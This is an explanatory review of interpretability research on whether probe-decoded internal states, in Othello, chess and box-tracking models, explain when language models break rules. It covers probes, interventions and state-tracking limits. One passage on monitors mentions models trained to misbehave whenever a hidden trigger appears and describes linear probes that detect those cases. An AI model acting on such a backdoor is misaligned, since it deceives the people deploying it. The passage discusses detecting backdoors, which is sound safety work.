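# Whether internal state representations explain when models keep or break constraints

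## Rules, states and the ways a model can come to break a rule

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in some experiments, a move in a game. Users usually want the model to follow certain rules, such as answering in French, not deleting a file that another program has open, or playing only legal chess moves. A constraint is any rule that forbids some actions, and a violation is an output or action that breaks a constraint.

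Violations are easy to count when a program can check the rule, but they are harder to explain. A model may make an illegal chess move because it has lost track of the pieces, or it may track them correctly and still move illegally. The move looks the same in both cases. Printing the current board in the prompt should help a model that has lost track, but there is little reason to expect it to help one that already has the board right.

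Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside networks, has two tools for telling these cases apart, though neither is as straightforward as it sounds. Researchers can read facts about the situation from the network's internal numbers, and they can change those numbers during a run to see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Rules that depend on a changing state

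The state is the set of facts about the situation that determine which actions a rule allows. For the rule "do not spend more than remains in the budget", the state is the amount left. In chess, it is mostly the positions of the pieces, plus a few facts their positions don't show, such as whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

Othello is a popular test case because its rules are short and its state changes a great deal. Two players share an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it flanks at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken row of opposing discs along a rank, file or diagonal lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official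 rules for the game Othello*, a player must flip all flanked discs even when this puts them at a disadvantage, may not pass while a legal move exists, and forfeits the turn when none does. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

In Othello, Black can open with a disc on D3 because D4 is white and D5 is black. But if Black plays C4 instead, which turns D4 black, and White answers on E3, Black can no longer play D3, even though it is still empty. A model that sees only the list of moves (C4, E3) has to work this out without being told the colour of any disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave this task to OthelloGPT, a small network they trained only on such lists.

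Constraints differ in how much of the state they depend on. "Do not play on an occupied square" requires only a record of which squares earlier moves have filled, while "flank at least one disc" also requires the discs' current colours. A rule like "do not use the word 'house'" forbids the same word whatever the model has already written, so about the only relevant state is whether the instruction still applies. If a model breaks that rule, a mistaken picture of the situation is unlikely to be the cause.

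A model is sound if it never breaks the rules of its domain. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines this condition exactly. Let W(s) be the set of valid continuations of a sequence s, and m(s) the continuation that the model picks. The model is sound if m(s) is in W(s) for every valid s that has a valid continuation. One counterexample is enough to refute soundness, so a low rate of illegal moves on a test set cannot establish it.

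### Reading a network and changing it

The numbers that a network computes internally are its activations. The models in question are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, and most of the interest lies in the residual stream, a running vector that the transformer keeps for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to:

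vector after layer n = vector after layer n−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, information that an early layer adds tends to remain in the vector, whether or not later layers use it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from a frozen model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds a constant and picks the answer with the highest score. For Othello, the natural design is to classify every square as empty, black or white. The answers for all the squares make up the decoded state, and a state error is a decoded state that differs from the true one.

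The rate of state errors depends on what counts as an error. If a probe reads each of 64 squares with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only about 53% of the time. Researchers therefore need to specify whether they count any wrong square as an error or only those that affect the move.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations during a run to see whether the output changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates one common form, activation patching, with a pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one stored component swapped in. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the answer depends on. In a model that plays a board game, the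 researcher might alter the activations until the probe reads D4 as white instead of black. If the model derives its moves from this record of the board, it should then favour moves that are legal on the altered board.

### Where a violation can come from

One explanation for the illegal D3 after C4 and E3 is a wrong state, in which the network's internal board still has D4 as white and D3 is therefore legal.

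The model may also represent the board correctly but lack the rule or misapply it. For example, it might have learned to treat any empty square next to an opposing disc as playable. This shortcut works in many positions but fails here, because D3 touches two white discs (on E3 and E4) without flanking either.

The network may also represent both the board and the rule, but another influence determines its output. D3 is a legal opening move, so it appears often near the start of games, and its frequency in the training data could outweigh what the network has computed about legality. In a chatbot, the competing influence might be a learned tendency to agree with the user.

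A use failure is a violation that the model commits even though the decoded state was correct. The term covers both faulty rules and correct rules that were overridden, because a probe for the board cannot distinguish them. A probe for legality might. If it decodes D3 as illegal and the model plays D3 anyway, some part of the network applied the rule, but the rule did not determine the move.

All of this assumes that the probe reads the state the model uses to choose its moves, which it may not. A network could hold a correct board that a probe finds easily, but choose its moves from a cruder record that is wrong. The violation would then look like a use failure when it was really a state error in a record the probe did not read. The reverse can also happen, when the probe is wrong but the record in use is correct. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories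 set for a pattern of activations to represent something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and it can be wrong. Blaming a violation on a wrong state assumes all three, but probe accuracy is evidence only for the first.

### Counting violations with and without a state error

Let V be the event that an action violates a rule, and D the event that the decoded state is correct. The three most important quantities are P(V | not D), the risk of a violation when the decoded state is wrong; P(V | D), the risk when it is correct; and P(not D | V), the share of violations in which the decoded state is wrong.

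In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 moves, and the decoded board is wrong at 400 of them. Forty of the 10,000 moves are illegal, including 30 of the 400 where the board is wrong.

| Decoded state (invented figures) | Moves | Illegal moves | Risk of an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Correct | 9,600 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| All moves | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

Of the 40 illegal moves, 30 (75%) came when the decoded board was wrong. An illegal move is 72 times as likely in that case, which seems to strongly support the view that this model breaks rules because it loses track of the board. But 370 of the 400 wrong boards still led to a legal move, so a wrong decoded board is a poor predictor of any particular violation.

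The share of illegal moves that come with a wrong board also depends on how common state errors are. Suppose both risks stay the same but state errors become ten times rarer, affecting 40 moves instead of 400. About 3 illegal moves then come with a wrong board and about 10 with a correct one, so the share drops to roughly 22%, even though the model turns boards into moves the same way as before. Readers therefore need both the share and the risks.

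A large gap between the risks also doesn't establish that the wrong board caused the illegal move. Crowded positions late in a game may be hard in every respect, so decoding errors and illegal moves may both be more common there without one causing the other. Comparing moves from similar positions only partly solves this problem.

Under a stricter test, the decoded state explains a violation only if the action would have been permitted in that state. If the probe misreads D4 as white, D3 is legal on the decoded board, so the error accounts for the move. If the probe reads D4 correctly but misreads H8 as white, D3 is still illegal on the decoded board, so the error does not account for the move. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 18 of the 30 illegal moves pass this test. The decoded board then explains 45% of all 40 violations, rather than the 75% given by the plain count. Balogh and Jelasity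 have measured this in chess models.

The test can be too easy to pass, because a decoded board with many errors will make some illegal moves legal by chance. A fair comparison would place the same number of errors at random on the board and measure how often the move becomes legal. The test also assumes that the decoded board is the one the model uses.

### Why a decodable state may be an unused one

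A high probe score shows that a model's activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property to produce its answer. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to how probing works. Researchers train the model on one task, freeze it, and then train the probe on another task, and this second step doesn't involve the model's own output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

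An earlier worry is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising. The gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task is the probe's selectivity. A linear probe trained to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one could also learn nearly arbitrary labels.

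State-tracking probes can easily outperform control probes trained on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes on state labels shuffled between sequences. On bracket sequences, the real probes reached 100% accuracy, while the control probes stayed near 24%, the level achievable from position in the sequence alone. This shows that the real probes weren't just memorising labels, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the state information they decode.

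For that, one has to intervene. Amnesic probing removes the property that the probe has found and watches the model's performance. If w is the direction in activation space that a linear probe reads, and h the activation vector, the experimenter replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. In practice researchers usually train a new probe on what remains and repeat. Belinkov's review sets two early results with language models side by side. In one, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations with the help of a probe and improved the model's agreement between subject and verb, so the probe had found something the model used. In the other, Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes read very well and found that performance need not fall much.

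More recent work gives clearer examples of models that barely use information a probe can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small models that match brackets, a task with an explicit state. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but deleting it had almost no effect. Cutting the single attention link to the bracket that the model had to close next made performance collapse. The models had only two layers with one attention head each, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in large models. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports a similar result in a network that predicts the motion of a physical system. A linear probe recovered the system's energy almost perfectly, yet setting the direction it read to other plausible values changed the next prediction no more than a change along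 a random direction did. Across the models in that paper, a measure of use predicted failure on unfamiliar data with a correlation of 0.97, while decodability could not predict failure because it was perfect in every model.

The result of an intervention also depends on the layer where it is made. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how one language model represents its user's expertise. Probes read this attribute best at layer 8, but changing it there did nothing. The same change past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect. An experimenter who intervened only at layer 8 would have wrongly concluded that the attribute doesn't affect the model's output.

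If deleting information from a model doesn't change its behaviour, the model may still use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, so that deleting one copy has no effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that later parts of a network can partly compensate for damage to earlier parts. Positive results can also mislead, because a deletion may remove unrelated information, and an added vector may change the output through a route that the model does not normally use. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. That seems right, so a count of state errors and use failures from probes alone is provisional.

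### Scoring an alarm

A monitor, which is a detector that runs beside a model and raises an alarm about violations, needs only a signal that correlates with violations, whether or not that signal helps cause them. Barez and colleagues give the example of models trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Simple linear probes identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, without anyone having to show what the model did with the direction that the probes read.

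AUROC, the usual score for such detectors, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted action. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Because AUROC compares one violation with one permitted action, it does not reflect how rare violations are, even though their rarity affects what share of alarms are false. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* makes this argument about hospital warning scores (the C-statistic is another name for AUROC), and the same arithmetic applies here. In the invented game record above, 40 of 10,000 moves were illegal. A detector that catches 99% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 1% of legal ones would raise about 40 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms would point to an illegal move.

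## Reading the board from models trained on game moves

Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT on lists of moves, without ever giving it the board as input. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc has its own token (the four centre squares start full). The network is a small transformer with 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters. Its weights start out random, as do the vectors that represent the squares, so it has no initial information that C4 is next to C5. Its only task is to predict the next move by assigning a probability to each of the 60 tokens, given the moves so far. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move actually played.

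Li and colleagues trained separate networks on two sets of games. The synthetic set has 20 million training games made of random legal moves. The championship set has about 140,000 games between expert human players, 80% of them used for training. Because the synthetic moves are random, the best prediction spreads the probability over all the legal moves, so the network in effect learns the rules. Championship players avoid many legal but bad moves, and a network trained only on their games has little way to tell those moves from illegal ones.

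Li and colleagues tested the networks on positions from games outside the training set, checking whether the most probable next move was legal. The network trained on synthetic games picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the one trained on championship games 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29% of the time.

A network could score well by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed one of the four possible opening moves in Othello, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorising whole move sequences cannot explain. The test is weaker evidence against memorising board positions, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

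The 0.01% also applies only to the network's first choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, generated 1,000 games from the synthetic-trained network by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Of these, 885 were legal throughout, which implies roughly 0.2% illegal moves per turn, about twenty times the first-choice rate. The championship network is more fragile than either figure suggests. Cao and colleagues recount that Vafa and others found in 2024 that it produces mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves is replaced with other legal ones.

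### From activations to a board

To find out whether the network keeps a record of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations. The input to a probe is the vector at the latest move, taken after one chosen layer. An ordinary program replays the same moves and supplies the correct label for each square. In a linear probe, the weights for one square form a 3 × 512 table, which gives one score each for empty, black and white. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities:

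p(class) = exp(score of that class) / sum of exp(score) over the three classes

The loss is −log p(correct class), known as cross-entropy. If the scores for D4 are 4 for white, 1 for black and 0 for empty, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The loss is then 0.07 if D4 is white and 3.07 if it is black. Training changes the probe's weights to lower the average loss.

Probe error rates need a baseline, because a probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong on only 47.05% of squares in these games. Linear probes on an untrained network were wrong on about 27% of squares, since even random weights preserve some trace of the earlier moves. On the network trained on synthetic games, linear probes did only slightly better, with a 20.4% error rate at the best layer. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute more complicated functions, reached 1.7% on the trained network, compared with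 25.4% at best on an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the network does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

About a year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the second half of that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They kept the linear probe but changed the labels, marking each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. The label of a disc that isn't flipped therefore switches every turn. The table gives the percentage of squares that each type of probe got right, with layers numbered from 0.

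| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| With hidden layer, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign, so its colour is given by the product m·t. If the activations carry m and t but not their product, a linear probe can only form a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + c, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

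The two black cases are (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their sums add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The sums for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product mt, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

The scores of the failed probes fit this account. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would be right on about 76.5% of squares (53% plus half of the remaining 47%). Nanda and colleagues measured about 75% for linear probes with black and white labels, and Li and colleagues measured just under 80%.

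In hindsight, the labels "mine" and "theirs" suit a network that has to predict moves for both sides. The flanking rule is the same for Black and White, so with these labels a single version of the rule can serve both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens) that attend only to the current player's past moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

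Anyone who counted the network's state errors using a linear probe with black and white labels would have found a mistake on one square in five, but nearly all of those mistakes came from the labels. When a probe fails, the network may lack the information, or it may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

Later work has confirmed the linear result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer. Three years after Nanda's paper, Cao and colleagues measured probe accuracies of 99.40% at layer 5 and 99.48% at layer 6 on 1,000 held-out games. Edits along the probes' directions also change which moves the network predicts, so its predictions depend on these directions.

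### Chess models trained on human games

The clearest Othello results came from networks trained on random games. For the network trained on championship games, even the best probe with a hidden layer got 9.4% of squares wrong. This left open whether a network represents the board well only when its training games cover the possibilities evenly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship dataset was too small and turned to chess, where game records are plentiful.

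Karvonen trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read the written record of a game one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), so they had to learn how to spell a move as well as which moves are legal. The larger network played legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

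A chess probe assigns each square one of 13 classes: blank, or one of six piece types belonging to either player. Karvonen used the mine/theirs scheme, with one set of linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, against about 75% in untrained networks. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network, while the larger one needed about 12 of its 16 layers to reach a similar level. So training on a large set of human games is enough for a network to learn to represent the board, at least in chess.

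In chess, however, linear probes can work with fixed white and black labels instead of mine/theirs labels, even though fixed labels failed on OthelloGPT. Balogh and Jelasity trained their own chess networks and, on one trained on 16 million Lichess games, probes with fixed labels got 97.0% of squares right. By the argument above, that network must carry the colour of its pieces in a linearly readable form. Fixed labels may work better in chess because a chess piece keeps its colour for the whole game, whereas an Othello disc can change colour many times.

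### More architectures and a more compact probe

Most of this work used small GPT-style networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic set, all of them made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 synthetic games, the rates ranged from 34% to 77%, so the rules took a lot of data to learn. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of about 3% to 6% even with the full set.

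This replicates the finding about legal moves more directly than the finding about boards. Yuan and Søgaard objected that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges information overall. They therefore learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than a probe for each square, and measured how well the two then matched. The similarity was high, up to 99% in some cases, which suggests that different architectures learn similar internal structures. But this score cannot count state errors, because two models can match while both represent a square such as D4 incorrectly.

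The most recent change concerns the form of the record. A linear probe for Othello consists of 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, and nothing in it links "D4 is mine" with "D5 is mine" or with "D4 is theirs". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each colour, and a map M that turns the network's activation vector h into a matrix B. The score for colour c on square s is then

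score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h)

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights, against 98,304 for the linear one. When the linear probe was compressed to the same size by a standard method, its accuracy was 85%, so the new probe's smaller size comes from its structure and not just from redundancy in the linear probe. The learned vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, since roughly 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belong to squares that touch it. The original linear directions could be nearly recovered from the smaller probe's weights.

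Lee and colleagues claim only that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored as tensor products, not that the model itself computes tensor products. When Cao and colleagues trained both kinds of probe under the same conditions, the new tensor product probe was slightly less accurate, scoring 99.20% to the linear probe's 99.37%.

### How empty squares flatter a probe

All of these accuracies are averages over every square, and in chess most squares are easy to classify because they are empty. Half the board is empty at the start, and captures empty more of it. With 12 pieces left, a probe that always predicts "blank" is right on 52 of 64 squares, or 81%, even though it locates no pieces.

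Karvonen reports separate F1 scores for blank squares and each type of piece. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the pieces of a given type and is usually right when it reports one. On the untrained 16-layer network, the probe scored 0.82 for blank squares but only about 0.48 for bishops, so much of the 75% baseline comes from blank squares. On the trained network, every type of piece scored between 0.98 and 1.00, so those probes do find the pieces.

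The gap is wider in the networks of Balogh and Jelasity, who also computed accuracy over only the squares that hold a piece or where the probe reports one. This accuracy was 91.8% for the Lichess network, compared with 97.0% over the whole board, and 88.1% for a network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 95.5%. The probes got worse at locating pieces as games went on, but whole-board accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty. Giving piece squares 2 to 20 times more weight when training the probe helped only slightly. An error rate of 8% on piece squares means that the probe typically gets one or two pieces wrong in a position with 20 pieces, and a single misplaced rook can change which moves are legal.

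Empty squares are easy to tell from occupied ones in Othello because a square never becomes empty again after a player has used it. Nanda and colleagues could do it with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention step. These easy squares raise a probe's overall accuracy. The effect is strongest in the opening, before the board fills up, but it still affects the average. If a probe with 99.4% overall accuracy never made a mistake about emptiness, all its errors would fall on the 47% of squares that hold a disc, and its error rate there would be about 1.3% instead of 0.6%.

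### From single squares to whole boards

Since a legal move depends on several squares at once, the next step is to ask how often the whole decoded board is right. With 99.4% accuracy per square and independent errors, the answer is

0.994⁶⁴ ≈ 0.68

so about 32% of decoded boards would have at least one wrong square. Yet OthelloGPT's first choice is illegal only 0.01% of the time. Even if every one of those illegal moves came with a wrong decoded board, the risk of a violation given a state error, P(V | not D), could be at most 0.0001/0.32, or about 3 in 10,000. For moves drawn at random from the network's probabilities, with about 0.2% illegal, the limit is still below 1%.

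The errors are probably not independent, but the conclusion holds even if they cluster as much as possible. In that case, each decoded board would be either entirely right or wrong on all 64 squares, and 0.6% of boards would be wrong, which is still 60 times the rate of illegal first choices. However, the calculation puts no limit on P(not D | V), because any number of the few illegal moves, from none to all, could occur with wrong boards.

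Networks have trouble producing an exact board even when researchers score them directly on it. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games for exact state tracking, a transformer got all 64 squares right in 81.25% of positions, or about 99.7% per square if errors are independent. Mamba-3, which has a different architecture, did so in 92.08%.

In OthelloGPT, then, the great majority of state errors do not lead to illegal moves. Many of them are probably on squares that don't affect whether the chosen move is legal. In the earlier example, a mistake about H8 does not affect whether Black can play D3. Even an error that makes D3 look legal leads to an illegal move only if the network then chooses D3, and there are usually other moves to choose from.

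Other errors may come only from the probe. Its accuracy varies with the layer, the labels and the type of probe, even though the network and its moves stay the same, so the probe must get some squares wrong that the network has right. The network may also use a different representation of the board from the one the probe reads. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that short decision trees, given the true board and the latest move, can predict well the activity of 913 of the 2,048 MLP units in layer 5. Many units in that layer therefore respond to the board, but this does not show that they get board information from the directions that probes read.

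The network may also not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which a probe got all 64 squares right. In some positions the probe didn't do so at any layer, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a cruder rule might be good enough. They could not tell whether the network uses such a rule because it fails to work out the full board, or doesn't work out the full board because the rule is enough.

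## How a model's record of a changing state goes wrong

A probe can show whether a network's record of the board is correct at one moment, but not how the network computed it. How the network computes the record matters for explaining violations, because some methods fail on long histories and others on particular kinds of change.

### Following objects between boxes

Suppose Box 1 holds an apple, Box 2 a book and Box 3 a clock, and a text then lists four swaps of contents.

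| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | book | clock |
| Swap 1 and 2 | book | apple | clock |
| Swap 2 and 3 | book | clock | apple |
| Swap 1 and 3 | apple | clock | book |
| Swap 1 and 2 | clock | apple | book |

A person would probably update the arrangement after every line, as the table does. A transformer needs at least one layer per swap to do this, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the current token and at earlier ones. If layer 1 computes the arrangement after the first swap, the second swap can't be applied before layer 2, so a network with 12 layers can track at most about 12 swaps this way.

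The network can instead combine neighbouring swaps before it works out where any object is. Together, the first two swaps move what was in Box 1 to Box 3, what was in Box 2 to Box 1, and what was in Box 3 to Box 2. The last two swaps do the same. One layer can combine the swaps in both pairs at once, and the next can merge the results into a single rearrangement, which puts the clock in Box 1. Each extra layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so 7 layers are enough for 100 swaps (2⁷ = 128).

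If the instructions name the objects, the network may not need to track where they are after each move. For example, suppose the text is "Move the apple from Box 1 to Box 2. Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 3. Box 3 contains the". From the last word, the network can look back for objects mentioned with Box 3 and find the apple. This takes only a few layers, however long the text is. But the same lookup for Box 2 would also find the apple, so the network needs some way to discount objects that have since been moved out of a box.

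### What a fixed number of layers can track

Theorists describe these limits in terms of circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits with gates that can count can solve for inputs of any length. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that tracking three objects through any series of rearrangements is in TC⁰, while tracking five is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. If NC¹ is the larger class, as is usually assumed, no such transformer can track five objects through series of every length.

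The result does not rule out a network that always gets an Othello board right, because an Othello game has at most 60 moves. A model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate arrangements, since the text it writes re-enters the network at the bottom layer.

Some kinds of change are easier to track than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four levels, which correspond to operations on variables in a computer program:

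- setting a value once and never changing it
- overwriting a value with a new one (x = 4, later x = 2)
- changing a value by an amount that depends on the old one (x = x + 5)
- swapping the values of two variables

Most chess moves look like overwriting under this scheme, since "Nf3" puts a knight on f3 regardless of what stood there before. An Othello move is harder to place that low in the scheme, because the discs it flips depend on the colours already on the board.

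In theory, one well-studied idealised transformer can handle the first three levels at any length, but trained transformers did much worse. The same paper trained networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. The transformers learned constants and overwriting at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell on longer sequences, in the best case only beyond about ten times the training length. They didn't fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one token to the next, stayed perfect at every length on all the levels except swaps. So a proof that some transformer could track a state is weak evidence that a trained one does.

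Li, Guo and Andreas studied which method models learn in training. They fine-tuned small language models, mainly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, asking for the arrangement after each step. To trace the computation, they used activation patching, in which they altered the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for every token up to a chosen position. They also studied the computation with linear probes.

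Using both methods, Li, Guo and Andreas found evidence that the models merge neighbouring changes. The probes could read the states of exponentially longer sequences at deeper layers, as expected if each layer doubles the length of sequence covered. They found no evidence that any model applied the changes one at a time or solved the whole problem in a constant number of layers.

Some of the models also used a shortcut. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and this parity is easy to compute by counting. With three objects there are six possible arrangements, and knowing the parity leaves only three. These models computed the parity in early layers and the rest by merging. Whether a model learned the shortcut could depend on just the order of its training examples.

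All the models were accurate on sequences up to roughly the training length, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. In the shortcut models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full arrangement. Where only the parity was still correct, a probe for parity would detect no state error, even though the model had the objects in the wrong places. A record can therefore be partly wrong, and a probe that reads only the correct part will make the resulting mistakes look like use failures.

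### Models that assemble the state when asked

These models had been trained specifically to track rearrangements. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined three ordinary language models without that training, CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. Each text describes seven boxes, then objects being added, removed or moved. In one example, the peach starts in Box 1 and the apple in Box 0. A watch is then put into Box 1, a jar is removed from Box 2, and the apple is moved to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the correct answers are the peach, the watch and the apple.

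Tang and colleagues tested whether the model keeps a running record of all seven boxes as it reads, or gathers information about one box only when that box is named in the question. They trained 100 "global" linear probes, one for each object in the dataset. Each had eight possible outputs, one for each box and one for "not present". Another 100 "local" probes predicted only whether a given object was in the box named in the question. All the probes took the activations at the final word, "the", as input.

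Most of the 100 objects are absent from any one text, which inflates a probe's accuracy just as empty squares do in chess. Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on only the objects that the text mentioned. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (guessing gives about 12%), while the local probes reached nearly 90% (guessing gives 50%). Another set of probes detected with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object. So the model had information about the other objects, but a linear probe could not recover which boxes they were in.

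A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, as the black and white labels in Othello showed. Tang and colleagues checked other places where a running record might be. Probes at the full stop after the last instruction and at other words of the question did no better than those at "the". Probes on the instructions also failed to find the updated contents of the boxes concerned. The model could still keep a record in a nonlinear form or spread over many tokens. But the local probes were just as simple and they succeeded, so the evidence favours a model that assembles the state on demand.

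Once it reaches the question, the model seems to combine all the relevant changes in parallel rather than work through them in order. If it worked through them in order, early layers would hold the box's original contents and later layers its final ones, so probes for older states should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state of the queried box and did not find this pattern.

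This differs from the layer-by-layer merging that Li, Guo and Andreas found. Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the texts, whose instructions name every object that moves and so make a direct lookup possible. If a model works out the contents of a box only when a question or an action requires them, a monitor that probes earlier tokens may not find them.

### Removing an object from every box

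The model handles an added object much as it handles one in the initial description. Attention heads use the box number in the question to find the position of the matching object in the text, and later heads fetch the object from that position. Removal is harder to handle by lookup because the object's name is still in the text.

To see how the models handle removal, Tang and colleagues compared the scores that CodeLlama-13B gave objects as the next word with and without a "Remove" instruction in the text. The instruction raised the scores of most objects mentioned, but it raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. This happened even when the question was about a different box, so the model seemed to suppress the object for every box.

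An intervention supported this interpretation. Probes could detect an object's removal from a particular box in the activations at two places in the instruction, the object's name and the box number. Deleting this "remove tag" from early-layer activations at the object's name made the model list the object again. Deleting it at the box number had no effect on whether the model listed the object, although the probes decoded the pairing of object and box more accurately there. The model had information about which box the object had left but did not rely on it.

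In the original dataset, every object occurs only once, so removing it from all boxes always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where doing this gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often each model wrongly dropped the object, and the share of those failures in which deleting the tag brought it back.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: dropped | Restored | Llama-3.1-70B: dropped | Restored |
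|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction names a box that the object is not in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The object is removed and later put into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The instruction in the first row is odd enough that a person might assume it was a mistake and remove the object from the box it is actually in. The other two situations are ordinary. A model that tracked files the same way could treat a document as gone from every folder after a user deleted one copy.

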